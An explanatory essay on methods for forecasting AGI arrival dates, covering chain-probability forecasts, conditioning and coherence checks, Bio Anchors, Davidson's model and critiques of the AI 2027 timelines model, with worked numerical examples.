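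They did not publish that lower figure, but suppose it was 20%. The four steps before chip production have a combined chance of 2.3%. By the formula, a correlation of only 0.1 between those four steps succeeding and industry building enough chips would raise the 20% to a conditional probability of 46%. Because such a small correlation can have a large effect when one event is rare, it is safer to estimate the conditional probability directly than to guess a correlation.

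Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that readers who think some steps practically coincide keep the least likely of them and set the others to 100%. One critic thought all five technical steps looked like aspects of a single trend. On that view, only the 16% for cheap inference remains, and multiplying it by the 38% for avoiding derailment gives 6%. This is too high if the authors conditioned properly, because their other four technical probabilities would already include the correlation. But even with this extreme assumption, the forecast is below 10%, the lowest estimate on the contest's panel, so correlation between the technical steps cannot explain the whole disagreement.

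### Picture the world in which the earlier steps have succeeded

The 30% chance that war derails progress comes from multiplying a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 by a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of conflict over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took a superforecaster group's 14% chance of a deadly conflict there within five years and extended it to 36% over fifteen. Their starting estimates were lower, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but they raised the total because rival countries might attack if they saw an American company approaching AGI.

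The 75% is high because in 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. But the war step comes after the step in which industry massively expands production. A critic objected that 30% was too high, because many of the new factories would be outside Taiwan and the island would probably matter far less. Sanders called this "a great criticism" and conceded that he and his coauthor might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023.

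If a severe war had only a 40% chance of causing a long enough delay, the risk of derailment by war would fall from 30% to 16%, and the overall forecast would rise from 0.40% to 0.48%. The concession matters less for its effect on the total than as a sign that the authors may not have conditioned fully elsewhere. Critics found two more possible cases:

- Strict regulation would slow research and factory building. Futures in which both have gone well are therefore mostly futures without it, which should raise the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by regulation. The authors had a reason to lower it, since machines that threaten people's jobs would alarm governments.
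- The authors use the historical rate of depressions, 10% in twenty years, for a world on track to transformative AGI. One commenter argued that investors in that world would be especially reluctant to abandon AI, and guessed that one depression in ten would cause a long enough delay, not one in two. The chance of avoiding derailment would then be 99% instead of 95%.

With 84% for war, 85% for regulation (a figure chosen for illustration) and 99% for depressions, the forecast becomes 0.6%.

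The same critic found an ambiguity about time. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success will probably come just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a war afterwards. Sanders answered that the derailment steps apply to futures that *would* reach transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing derailed them, so a war in 2030 counts even though it comes before success. His answer is coherent, but it limits the objection about Taiwan. In a future on track for 2043, most of the new factories may still be unbuilt in 2030, and a war then would do much more damage than one in 2040.

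Forecasters can also condition on too much. Sanders pointed out that if training an early AGI takes 10^30 operations or more, that AGI cannot help to build the chips for its own training. A forecaster may assume help from the weaker AI that comes before it, but not from the AGI itself. One way to avoid both mistakes is to write every step as a full sentence that states what already exists, and in which year.

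### Count what could speed things up

Christiano argued that the 70% for war is really the factor by which considering war lowers a forecast made without it, rather than the probability of a separate step. The calculation should also include considerations that raise the forecast.

Even a single event can make AGI by a given date either more or less likely. A commenter thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 *more* likely, for instance by starting a race between governments. The chance would be higher if the war began by 2030 and close to zero if it began in 2041.

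Another critic rebuilt the calculation to include three accelerating events: an international race comparable to the space race, breakthroughs by a superintelligent but expensive AGI, and rapid economic growth that pours money into AI. He gave each a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by 2043 in futures that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The calculation, with the same rounding as his, is:

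P = P(on track) × P(no derailment) + P(off track) × P(acceleration)

P = 0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 = 14%

The forecast has risen from 0.4% to 14% without any change to the original ten numbers. If each event had a 1% chance, the forecast would be about 3%. The original chain contributes less than half a percentage point to either result. The rest depends on the chance of acceleration, which the essay discusses but does not include as a number. Sanders replied that it was "very reasonable" to include such events and that doing so gives much higher numbers.

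The critic also gave the best argument against his own figures. If success by 2043 is so unlikely, futures on track for it are probably only just on track, so a small setback is enough to make them miss the date. Futures that are off track may miss it by decades, so an event that saves five years would not be enough.

The authors' forecast for 2100 gives a rough idea of how many futures narrowly miss the 2043 deadline. If the probability they add after 2043 were spread evenly, about 7% of all futures would reach transformative AGI between 2043 and 2053. Suppose each of the three events has a 5% chance of happening and saves ten years. Then 14% of those near misses would meet the deadline, and the forecast for 2043 would be about 1.4%. For a single such event to make 5% of all the futures that would otherwise miss the deadline meet it, the event would have to happen in most of the near misses.

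So 14% seems too high unless the events can save several decades. A very capable AGI whose only drawback was its cost might save that much time. But 0.4% is too low even if the events save only ten years.

### Look for evidence that appears twice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the slow progress of driverless cars as evidence for both the algorithm step and the learning step. Christiano objected to this double use. He added that, by their estimate of the brain's computing power, the cars would also have had too little computation. A problem with algorithms, learning or computation could explain the delay on its own.

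Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that self-driving cars have poor algorithms and, independently, a 50% chance that learning from the real world is slow however good the algorithms are. Either problem would make the cars late, and without both they would arrive on time. If the cars are late, he can rule out the quarter of cases with neither problem, so the chance that learning is slow rises from 50% to 67%. If he then learns that the algorithms are poor, that is enough to explain the delay, and the chance that learning is slow returns to 50%.

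In 2023 both sides agreed that nobody had algorithms that learned as people do. By this reasoning, the delay in finding them was only weak evidence of how fast machines would learn once somebody had them. Counting the delay against several steps can greatly lower the final probability. If three steps start at 50% and the same evidence lowers each to 33%, their product is 3.7%. If it lowers only one of them, the product is 8.3%.

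The record of driverless cars can still inform two steps if each step draws on a different part of it. The slow progress may be evidence about algorithms, while the cost of test fleets and safety drivers is evidence about real-world practice. Forecasters can find evidence they have used twice by listing the main evidence beside each step. For each repeated item, they can ask whether it would still be surprising if they already knew the outcome of the earlier step.

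### Work out what else the numbers predict

Probabilities about 2043 often imply something about much earlier events. Christiano multiplied the essay's 60% chance of having the algorithms by a 20% chance that an AGI needs no more than 10^17 FLOP/s. The result is 12%, so the authors seemed to think machines were very unlikely to match a brain by 2043 with that much computation. If driving takes a tenth of a brain, it should then need about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 100 times the 10^14 Christiano attributed to the computers in self-driving cars.

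Anyone who believes this should be very surprised if the cars work at all, however much data they have. The forecaster would expect the cars to fail, and so could learn little if they did. Sanders called the argument excellent and wondered whether to change his estimate, though he found himself "resistant".

He also described in advance how progress in driverless taxis would affect his forecast for AGI. If they still had trouble with crowded parking lots in 2030, he would lower the forecast. If they were common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he would keep it the same. If they learned new roads and rules so fast that they spread to every country, he would raise it considerably.

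A forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts he might later hold, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose he gives AGI by 2045 a 30% chance and driverless taxis spreading worldwide by 2030 a 25% chance. He says he would raise his AGI forecast to 60% if the taxis spread and lower it to 25% if they didn't. The average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 25%, or about 34%, rather than 30%. He should either start at 34% or plan to drop to 20% if the taxis fail to spread.

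Forecasters should therefore not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that nearly everyone it follows kept their date for AGI or moved it later during 2025, and that everyone who changed it between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They all read the same news, and it may have surprised them all, so this pattern does not prove that they were incoherent. They would have been incoherent if they had expected in December to choose earlier dates by April and had waited to do so.

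Another example is the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, in which experts forecast METR's time horizon for the best AI at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. The same group's median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight by the middle of 2030 would require only one doubling every three years or so.

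These answers imply that progress will slow to about a fifth of its pace as soon as 2026 ends. That is possible, but it needs a reason. Neither number would look odd on its own. The superforecasters' median date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown. Before the survey closed, METR had measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Multiply a conditional date by its condition

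The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about AGI, by its definition that covers only non-physical work. The median expert gave it an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. News of a "median of 2050" can therefore mislead. The chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same multiplication works for the other dates in the survey:

| Year | Chance by then if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
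|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the conditional median.

These products are only approximate because the median of a set of products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give AGI before 2100 chances of 60%, 80% and 95%, and give it chances of 50%, 20% and 90% of arriving by 2050 if it comes before 2100. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 30%, 16% and 86%, and the median of those is 30%. The approximation would be accurate if the experts nearly agreed, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. To get the exact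 median, the institute would have to multiply each expert's answers before combining them.

The wording adds another complication, because respondents must estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They therefore have to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel's early results, contained an error involving one such question, which the institute corrected after readers objected.

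The panel's numbers also provide a check on the 0.4%. Interpolating between 2039 and 2050 in the table gives about a 27% chance of the panel's AGI by 2043. Transformative AGI is harder to reach in most respects, so a lower probability for it is consistent with the panel's figure. But anyone who accepts both figures must believe that transformative AGI has only a 1.5% chance of arriving by 2043 even if the panel's AGI does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own estimates for robots, chips and avoiding derailment multiply to 10%, so the remaining factor of seven would have to come from slow learning in physical jobs and from the panel's looser limit on cost. Anyone who finds that too pessimistic has to reject either the panel's dates or the 0.4%.

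### Compare targets that should arrive together

AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asked them when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same will be true of every *occupation*. The two dates ought to be similar, but in the 2023 survey the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

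An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that can do every task would need another 69 years to do every occupation. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because the questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them.

Mostly different researchers answered the questions about tasks and occupations, so individuals may have been coherent even though the combined results were not. But AI Impacts divided them at random, and two large random groups should hold similar views, so the wording must have changed the answers. People asked about occupations also considered particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties they would not think of when asked about "every task". Alternatively, thinking about whole jobs may make people overestimate the obstacles.

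The two dates would have to be closer together to be coherent, but coherence alone doesn't determine what they should be. A forecaster who cites only 2047 or only 2116 as the opinion of AI researchers leaves out the researchers' other, conflicting answer.

### What coherence says about accuracy

A coherent forecast can still be badly wrong, so it matters whether coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. They asked the models for sets of related probabilities about events in 2024, such as the chance of one event, the chance of another if the first happened, and the chance of both. They measured how inconsistent the answers were, then compared this with the models' accuracy in forecasting events whose outcomes were known.

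The table shows the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy for some of the ten tests. A value near 1 means the less consistent models were also less accurate.

| Test | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two steps | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Multiplying three steps | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
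| Limits on the chance that at least one of two events happens | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The tests of conditional probability best predicted forecasting errors, and they also matter most for a chain forecast. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are better at both the consistency tests and forecasting. However, mistakes on a general test of college knowledge predicted forecasting errors less well, with correlations of 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Failing the multiplication test therefore seems to be a sign of poor forecasting in particular, at least among the few models in the study.

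Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest consistent ones. The corrected answers were more consistent on the tests the program used to make the corrections, but not reliably on other tests. They were also not reliably more accurate.

These results come from old language models and questions that were settled within months, so they may not apply to people who forecast AGI decades ahead. Still, they fit the view that incoherence is a useful warning sign, though coherence is only weak evidence that a forecast is good. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the tests. Someone who knew nothing about AI could also give each of ten steps a 50% chance, conditional on the steps before it, and correctly multiply them to get about 0.1%.

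## Forecasts that add up quantities instead of multiplying events

In a chain forecast, each step either succeeds or fails by the deadline. But several inputs to AI are amounts, and more of one can make up for less of another. The effective compute of a training run is the developer's spending, times the FLOP each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. Ten times the spending, a hundred times the FLOP per dollar and a hundred times the efficiency would be enough. If FLOP per dollar rose only tenfold, the developer could still reach the target by increasing spending a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

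Multiplying amounts adds their orders of magnitude. The total is 5 in both cases (1 + 2 + 2 in the first, 2 + 1 + 2 in the second). A forecaster should therefore compare the total with the requirement instead of setting a separate target for each input.

Multiplying probabilities is still the right method when progress on one condition cannot make up for a shortfall in another. A company cannot bring the cost of a machine worker below $25 an hour by spending more on it, so only better chips and better algorithms count towards that target. Better algorithms also cannot reverse the effects of a war or replace the hands a robot needs.

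### A worked example

Suppose the cost of running an AI has to fall by five orders of magnitude. A forecaster expects hardware to provide 1.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and algorithms to provide 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. (If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the result lands within one standard deviation of the average about two-thirds of the time.) The expected total is 4.5. If the two gains are independent, its standard deviation is:

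√(0.5² + 1.5²) = 1.58

The requirement of 5 is 0.32 standard deviations above the expected total, so the gains are large enough with a probability of 38%.

A second forecaster has the same beliefs but builds a chain. He requires hardware to provide two orders of magnitude, which has a 16% chance, and algorithms to provide three, which has a 50% chance. He multiplies these and gets 8%. He counts 30 futures out of 100 as failures even though their total is large enough, because one input misses its own target. For example, hardware provides only 1.5 orders of magnitude while algorithms provide four.

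The example assumes that the gains are independent, but a boom in AI investment would probably improve both chips and algorithms. A correlation of 0.5 between the two gains would raise the probability only from 38% to 39%. Correlation matters more when the target is far from the expected total. If the cost had to fall by eight orders of magnitude, the same correlation would double the chance of success, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

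Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do add quantities within their cost step. In their grid, an AGI that needs a hundredth of the computation can reach the same price with chips a hundredth as good, so the 16% does not contain the second forecaster's mistake. But the grid has no separate entry for how much algorithms improve after the first AGI, and the forecaster still has to apply any savings to the learning and production steps by hand.

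### How Bio Anchors works

Forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three asked when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a brain. Bio Anchors asks instead when somebody will be able to afford to *train* a transformative model, which takes far more computation than running one. The method has four steps:

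1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower this requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much computation the richest project could buy each year, from the price of chips and the willingness to spend.
4. For each year, calculate the probability that the project can afford the requirement.

For the first step, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used six comparisons with biology, called anchors. Three of them assume a neural network that performs about 10^16 FLOP per second of thought at human speed, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. Cotra multiplied this by the number of examples the network needs and the length of each in seconds. For instance, learning from 3 × 10^13 examples of 32 seconds each takes 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or about 10^31 FLOP.

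Her biggest source of uncertainty was the length of an example, which she called the effective horizon. A model that handles customer calls might learn from each word or from each call of a few minutes. A model that has to learn a new profession might need to practise for months before anyone can tell whether it is improving. Most jobs mix short and long skills, and the average length depends heavily on the mix. Suppose 80% of the practice goes to one-second skills, 80% of the rest to ten-second skills, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average example is then 15 minutes long. If each share is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, which makes training about 100,000 times as expensive.

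The table gives the middle estimate for each anchor and the probability Cotra assigned to it.

| Anchor | Training computation, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a brain computes while growing up | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
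| Neural network, examples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution: what all animal brains have computed | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That comes to 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the estimate a thousandfold, partly because machines need more experience than people and babies are born with useful instincts. She then reasoned that if such a small training run were enough, some company would already have done it, since AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train and many companies could have spent far more. She therefore removed the lowest values, about 30% of this anchor's probability, which raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

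For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation all animals perform each second. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm that might perform 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumed 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. This gives 10^25 FLOP each second and 10^41 in total. Including humans barely changes the total, since seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP each second, less than the worms.

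Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked Cotra's figure by estimating how much computation the energy Earth has received from the Sun could support if living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain or body does. Their limits were 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Both are below Cotra's figure by less than a factor of ten, which matters little when the anchors differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

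According to Karnofsky, training a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021. Bio Anchors forecasts that transformative AI will probably arrive this century because it expects better algorithms, cheaper chips, and spending that grows to $1 trillion and beyond to make such training affordable. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

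### An upper bound or a prediction

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in an essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and programs use computation in different ways, so the amount a brain uses is almost no guide to how much the first AGI will need. He expected researchers to build AGI by a method nobody had yet thought of, so Cotra's estimates of parameters and training examples might not describe it. He also recalled an old joke that AI forecasts always put AGI thirty years away, as Cotra's did.

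Karnofsky had already defended a more modest reading of the forecast in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that once somebody can afford the crude method Cotra describes, they can use it or a cheaper one. Finding a better method would therefore make AGI arrive sooner than her date, so the date still works as a rough upper limit. Replying to Yudkowsky, he repeated this argument and added that Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive beside the usual assumption that AGI was too distant to think about.

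The argument depends on whether the crude method would work. Yudkowsky suspected that it would not, and that scaled-up versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. If so, the cost of the crude method does not set a limit. The evidence so far favors Karnofsky on this point, because developers kept enlarging the same general kind of model and it kept improving.

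A bound is also less useful than a prediction. If we know only that AGI must arrive by about 2052, it could arrive in 2030 or in 2050, so we still know little about its probability by 2043. Cotra treated her median as a rough central estimate rather than only a bound, so it is fair to judge it as an estimate.

### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that Cotra was right about the main idea, since AI did improve mostly because developers used more computation, but that a median in the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he wrote the story of the AI 2027 scenario, which describes a very early arrival.

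He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card for a later model by Tom Davidson. The report card compares the growth both forecasts assumed with Epoch AI's measurements. The table's assumed figure for physical computation follows from the other two.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
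| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices. They left out the growing length of training runs, which partly explains why they underestimated the growth of physical computation. Underestimating algorithmic progress had the largest effect. Growing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the rate they assumed and 12 at the measured rate. Correcting only algorithmic progress reduces the 22 years to 13, while correcting only physical computation reduces them to 18.

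Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the rate because a transformative task would be broader than classifying pictures and because researchers could not work on it directly. Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. The rest comes from the study, because matching AlexNet was an easy target and efficiency has usually improved faster on hard ones.

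The anchors themselves matter much less. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network learning from examples that last hours to days would barely change the forecast dates.

This record tests only the inputs. AGI has not arrived, so nobody knows whether 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms was a good guess, and even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. Alexander treats a corrected date of 2030 as a success because it matches what many people now expect, but the model and those people could be wrong in the same way.

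### Davidson's model and its correction

Davidson's 2023 model starts from Bio Anchors and adds feedback. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it attracts investment and takes over some of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up further improvement. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In another result, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

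Crox's correction moves full automation from about 2040 to about 2030, but faster growth alone moves it only to late 2034. Crox also guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model assumes a fixed gap in effective compute between automating a few tasks and automating all of them, so if AI could already automate a few, full automation would take much less compute than Davidson thought. This lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

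That guess matters as much as all the measured growth rates. It alone moves the model's date to 2032. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and acknowledged that the figure was hard to support with evidence. The corrected forecast therefore combines well-measured trends with a judgement about how much research a chatbot could do in 2024.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. None of the project's forecasters gave 2027 as their median date, but they considered it plausible. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025) criticized the model's code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

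The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon, in this case the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. The forecasters then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Eli Lifland said ten years and Nikola Jurkovic six weeks. They also had to choose a curve. They gave about 40% to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve:

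Time for n doublings = 4.5 months × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The result never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so after 45 months the horizon is infinite regardless of its starting length. The table applies both curves to different starting points and targets, counting a working year as 2,000 hours. It leaves out the model's additional adjustment for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% quicker |
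|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Six weeks | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | Ten years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | Ten years | 52 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

The last row shows the flaw in the accelerating curve. On that curve, an AI that can work for only 15 billionths of a second, and so is almost useless, becomes a superhuman coder less than a year after one that starts at 15 minutes. A Reddit user made the same change in the project's own code, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

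The forecasters expected acceleration partly because horizons had recently doubled about every three and a half months, twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. They also thought that someone who can do week-long projects needs few extra skills to do year-long ones. titotal answered that the evidence for the recent speed-up consisted of few data points, which many other curves would also fit. Long projects may also be harder for AI to learn, because people publish many tutorials for short tasks and few for long ones.

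The code treated the 10% as exact, although it is one of the numbers that most affect the result. The allowance for AI that speeds up research, when applied to earlier years, also implied that AI research moved about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up part of that research by 3% to 30%.

The project's preferred method was its second, which estimates when AI will match the best people on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench and then adds time for the remaining gaps. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen by hand. Lifland agreed to make this clear.

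### Many curves through the same points

To show how little METR's data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters. Both matched the past data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

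Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal with a $500 reward and promised to fix most of the mistakes. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their model was the best available. They first said the critique would not change their median much, but later said it might. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement about how closely a model must match past data, and finds some of titotal's demands excessive. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect forecasts, although it too describes the accelerating curve as suspicious.

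Measurements since then have ruled out some of the slower curves, at least for the first year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 15 minutes in February 2025, and an early version of Mythos reached 3.1 hours about 14 months later. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, predicts one hour by then. The exponential in the table predicts 2.2 hours, and the accelerating curve predicts 2.9. The result supports the project's view that the recent pace would last. It can't show that the pace is accelerating, because METR changed its set of tasks in between and its estimates for single models are too uncertain to distinguish 2.2 hours from 2.9. The measurements are also consistent with a curve that levels off at ten hours.

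Lifland had already revised the model when the critique appeared. He treated the 10% as uncertain and added detail about researchers and computing power, which moved his median for a superhuman coder to 2030 under his preferred method. He also assigned a higher probability, about 90%, to growth *eventually* accelerating, but titotal could find no new justification for the increase.

In December 2025 the project replaced both methods with the model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which is in the same line as Bio Anchors and Davidson's work. It forecasts effective compute and links it to the time horizon, so the forecast date now moves later if spending on chips slows. The shape of the curve still matters a great deal. A reader of titotal's critique tried the new model and singled out as crucial the number that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon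 becomes. In its 2026 updates, the project forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI could replace a company's researchers in 2027.

### The conditions inside a quantity model

Each of these models depends on a series of conditions, even though none lists ten events and multiplies them. Bio Anchors calculates when enough computation will be affordable. Reading this as the date of transformative AI assumes that training works at that size, developers can arrange the practice, somebody will spend the money, and no war or law gets in the way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that enough computation is affordable by some date. If arranging the practice has an 80% chance given the computation, and avoiding serious disruption has an 80% chance given both, this route has a 32% chance of succeeding by then.

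The missing conditions do not necessarily make Bio Anchors too optimistic, because other routes to transformative AI raise the total probability again. Karnofsky notes that, by the report's own account, its probabilities are probably too high for the next few years, when such obstacles are hard to clear in time, and too low more than fifty years out, when researchers may have found another way. The forecast also assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if training takes more computation than the evolution anchor suggests. This caps the probability for 2100 at 90%, whatever happens to the price of chips.

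The AI 2027 model depends on METR's software tasks representing real research, and on the trend continuing until time horizons are hundreds or thousands of times as long as at the start. A forecast that multiplied probabilities would give each assumption its own probability, which a reader could dispute. The AI 2027 model includes both assumptions in the choice of curve and threshold, so a reader who doubts them has no number to change.

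### Testing the structure as well as the inputs

People usually test a forecasting model by changing one input at a time and seeing how far the date moves. Cotra let readers do this, yet her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical estimate. Astral Codex Ten cites one explanation from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra gave a range for the computation required but used single values for how fast algorithms improve and chip prices fall.

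Uncertainty about the growth rate can change a forecast even when the expected rate stays the same. Suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of four, and grows 3.6-fold a year. It gains 6.7 orders of magnitude in twelve years, and the chance that this is enough is 9%. Now suppose the growth rate is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. Over twelve years that adds up to a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and the chance rises to 14%.

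Changing the inputs cannot reveal a mistake in how the model combines them. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a discussion of a review of Cotra's report, one commenter points out that the right way to combine the anchors depends on what they mean. Suppose the requirement is 10^30 FLOP under one anchor and 10^36 under another, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and a developer can afford 10^30.

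| What the two anchors mean | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| Two independent routes to AGI, either of which would do | 51% |
| One of them is right, with equal chances | 26% |
| Two independent, equally good measurements of one quantity | 8% |
| Two independent requirements, both necessary | 1% |

Cotra used the second rule, with unequal weights. It fits her description of the anchors as rival hypotheses about the cheapest way to train a transformative model. But her two estimates here can give anything from 1% to 51% depending on the rule, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

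Another good test is to try extreme inputs. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds should take much longer to become a superhuman coder than one that starts at 15 minutes. If a model gives almost the same date for both, the choice of curve is determining the result. A forecaster can also leave out the most recent data points, fit the model to the rest and check whether it predicts them. This would have been a weak test for AI 2027, because METR had published only 11 data points, but it would at least have penalised curves that fit the past badly.

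Finally, a forecaster can run several models with different structures and publish the result of each. Suppose ordinary exponential growth gives a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and an accelerating curve gives 70%. Someone who finds the curves equally likely would report 40%. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from one curve to the other changes the forecast to 28% or 52%. Readers who see only the 40% may argue about chip prices, when most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of curve.
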